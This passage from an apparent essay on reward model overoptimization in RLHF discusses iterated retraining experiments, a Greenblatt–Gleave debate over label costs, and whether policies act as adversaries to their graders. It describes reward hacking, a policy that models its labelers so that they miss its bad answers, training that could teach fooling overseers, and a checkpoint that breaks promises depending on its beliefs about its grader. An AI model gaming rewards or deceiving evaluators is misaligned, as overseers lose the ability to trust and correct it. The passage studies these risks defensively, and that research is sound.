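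In this example, each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.0 to the gain, without limit, so a million rounds would supposedly give a gain of about 23. Gao and colleagues note that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because their formula fails over very short distances. They also say that repetition doesn't help with the losses that α captures, such as those from regressional Goodhart. A new reward model still has noise that the optimizer can select for.

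The prediction relies on two assumptions, which a policy that adapted to the retraining could break.

The first assumption is that α and β stay the same in every round. Suppose that by the third round, the policy has learned to impress labelers with answers that are no better, and α falls to 0.2. The first two rounds each add about 1.17, but the third and fourth add only about 0.17 each. The total is about 2.7, hardly more than a single round would have given. Selection alone could have this effect if labelers consistently overrate some feature of the answers. A policy that modeled its labelers could make the effect worse by choosing answers that would train the next reward model to make errors that the policy could exploit.

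The second assumption is that the distances add up. They might not if each round partly reversed the last, for example by replacing padding with flattery and then flattery with padding. With a strategic policy, the problem is different: distance may be a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-targeted change to a policy could substantially alter its behavior. A policy that misbehaved only in a few important situations could stay close to the starting model on average.

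Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replacing the labelers. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model each round, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed by then, but the gains diminished after three rounds and a little overoptimization remained.

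The best results came from keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that resumes training each round from where it stopped, which was the worst option here. This doesn't refute the formula, which predicts a gain from dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds, because these rounds were long enough for the policy to overoptimize within them. But the result shows that new labels don't automatically repair a damaged policy.

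According to Wolf and colleagues, the policy failed to recover because prolonged training had reduced the variety of its answers, which left later training with few alternatives to reinforce. This explanation is simpler than resistance to correction, which someone who thought of the policy as an adversary might see in the same failure. The experiment can't show what happens when a policy misleads its labelers, because the gold reward model both supplied the labels and measured the results.

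### How many labels a weak reward model costs

In the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's 2023 essay about exploitable helper systems, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged the essay and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI replied. Their disagreement centered on repeated RLHF.

Greenblatt argued that the main effect of a weak reward model is that developers need more human labels. The reward model only has to be accurate on the kinds of answers the current policy gives. When the policy starts giving answers that the reward model scores wrongly, people see those answers and correct them, and the developer can then optimize a little further. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy from moving too far between corrections. Greenblatt therefore described RLHF as fault tolerant, and expected it to need fewer labels as models improved.

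This argument assumes that people can recognize the bad answers. If they can, exploiting the reward model should be a fairly harmless failure that appears early and gives companies a commercial reason to fix it. Greenblatt accepted the assumption but considered recognizing bad answers a separate problem from the reward model's weakness.

Gleave largely agreed about ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback. At worst, the policy would move from one error to another without ever becoming useful, which probably wouldn't be dangerous. But Gleave thought this training could require an enormous number of labels, perhaps growing exponentially instead of linearly.

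Suppose a reward model wrongly scores 20 features of an answer, such as length and tone, which can occur in any combination. Twenty corrections are enough if correcting a feature once fixes it everywhere, but the reward model needs more than a million if it must be trained on every combination separately. Gleave doubted that the corrections in RLHF would generalize better than deliberate adversarial training, which has left models vulnerable.

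Gleave also doubted that labels would arrive fast enough. If RLHF only has to bring out an ability that the starting model already has, a few labels may be enough. But it would take many more training steps to teach a model to do a task much better than any human can. Developers couldn't afford fresh labels for all those steps, so they would rely on the reward model for longer, and the policy would exploit it. Greenblatt replied that a model good enough to imitate the people who wrote its training data might already have the necessary abilities.

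Later work gives Greenblatt some support on the number of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares ordinary RLHF, which collects all its labels first, with a method that updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. This method uses 100 small networks to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the method collects a label for the pair these networks disagree about most.

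With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Frequent labels alone were not enough, since earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal, which makes the sampled answers slightly more likely whatever their score.

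The experiment doesn't settle the harder part of the disagreement, because the same large reward model simulated the human choices and scored the final answers. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would have looked like an improvement. Asghari and colleagues show that developers can use labels much more efficiently when the labels are right, or at least when the test has the same errors.

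Theoretical work has also made progress on the exponential data requirements that worried Gleave. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees for online RLHF depended exponentially on some of the model's parameters. It proposes a way of choosing comparisons for which the bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning, depends only polynomially on all of them. The earlier bounds didn't prove that training needs exponentially many labels, and the new bound holds only under the theory's assumptions, but it shows that exponential growth isn't inevitable in that setting.

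Gleave also worried that developers who accidentally reward bad behavior may train a component inside the policy that works against their interests. If they later discover the behavior and penalize it, training might remove the component or teach it to fool the overseers better. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect this, because being rewarded for one error after another shouldn't have much effect on how the policy behaves elsewhere.

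Whether the policy is an adversary matters most here. If exploiting a reward model teaches the policy only separate habits, each correction removes one of them, and the number of labels needed is a fair measure of the problem. But the policy may instead learn something general about satisfying graders, which it could apply where people can't check. The reward-seeking experiments suggest that this sometimes happens, but the evidence is too mixed to assume that ordinary RLHF usually does this. Gleave later said that this worry wasn't central, and that exploitable overseers would be a concern even if developers restarted the policy after every update.

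Gleave had suggested something close to such a restart in the original exchange. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, collect human feedback on the result, then return the policy to its last checkpoint and retrain it with a corrected reward model. The final policy would keep less of what it had learned from exploiting errors. Gleave expected this to need more labels and proposed measuring how many, as an estimate of the extra work a weak reward model causes. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original model was the most robust approach. Restarting seems a sensible precaution under either view of the policy, if the developer has the resources.

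Neither side's argument solves the problem of answers that people can't judge. A policy that optimizes without intent may produce some bad answers that labelers happen to recognize, but one that modeled its labelers could limit its bad answers to those they would miss, and fresh labels would then reinforce the deception. The developer would need better ways to judge the answers before more labels could help.

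### Motives and responsibility

"The model gamed its reward" and "the developers rewarded padding" can describe the same training run. A reader of the first sentence may ask what the model wanted, while a reader of the second may ask why the developers chose that reward. Critics of intentional language worry that sentences like the first make it easier to overlook the people involved.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI systems in human terms, gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. People might talk about the car's poor judgment, although the responsibility lies with its developers, the company or the operators. The law assigns responsibility to people and organizations, not tools, so it can matter who is the subject of the sentence.

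The term "misspecification" draws attention to the developers' role, but many writers also describe the policy as exploiting the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls reward hacking a manifestation of reward misspecification, and in the same passage describes an agent that exploits flaws in its reward function. These descriptions are compatible because a policy can learn to exploit a flaw that the developers introduced.

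Developers' responsibility for a policy's failures depends less on the policy's motives than the word "adversary" suggests. A zoo is responsible for an escaped tiger whether or not the tiger meant to escape. If anything, developers who suspect that their policy could become an adversary have a stronger duty to take precautions. They are using the word as an excuse only if they use it to imply that they couldn't have prevented the failure.

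"Misspecification" can also mislead, because it suggests a mistake in a formula that the developer only has to correct. Correcting the reward doesn't change a policy that has already learned from the old one to look for loopholes.

A separate criticism is that intentional language can claim more than the evidence supports. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, and argues that the newer field is repeating some of the older one's methodological errors. For example, a model's ability to distinguish test conversations from real ones doesn't by itself show that the model knows it is being evaluated. The paper doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and it acknowledges that some of the research already follows good practice.

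A policy might behave differently on tests because it represents a test or an evaluator, or because it responds to some other feature of test prompts. The difference in behavior fits both explanations. A classifier can similarly separate long answers from short ones without representing what an essay is.

People usually defend intentional language by citing Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that such language is justified if it predicts behavior successfully. This defense works better for some policies than for others. Saying that Gao and colleagues' policies wanted high scores adds nothing to the explanation that training selected high-scoring answers. But when Højmark and colleagues changed what a late o3 checkpoint believed about its grader, it went from usually breaking a promise to usually keeping it. A habit of breaking promises can't explain that change, but the change makes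 sense if the checkpoint does what it expects the grader to reward.

The two positions overlap. *Lessons from a Chimp* calls for caution in inferring mental states from behavior, and an experiment that reverses a model's beliefs is one way to be cautious. The defense from prediction supports intentional language only when it predicts something. Avoiding such language altogether also has a drawback, because a developer who refused to consider that a policy might respond to beliefs about its grader would have little reason to run the experiment.

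Developers usually have to act before they know which label is right, so it matters how bad each possible mistake would be. In the table, the labels are working assumptions about a particular policy.

| Label | What it assumes | Remedy it suggests | Error if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The policy uses what it knows about its grader for an aim its developers don't share | Keep details of the grader out of reach, test how behavior changes with beliefs about the grader, and distrust good results on recognizable tests | The developer looks for hidden motives and leaves an ordinary flaw in the reward |
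| Unintending optimizer | Training finds errors in the reward model, but the policy doesn't aim at them | Limit optimization, add adversarial examples to the reward model's training data, and collect fresh labels | The developer expects failures to show up in the outputs, and a strategic policy hides them |
| Neither, only a misspecified reward | The reward favors the wrong behavior, and no opponent is involved | Correct the reward and improve the comparisons behind it | The developer fixes the known mistake but overlooks rarer errors that optimization can find, or what the policy has already learned |
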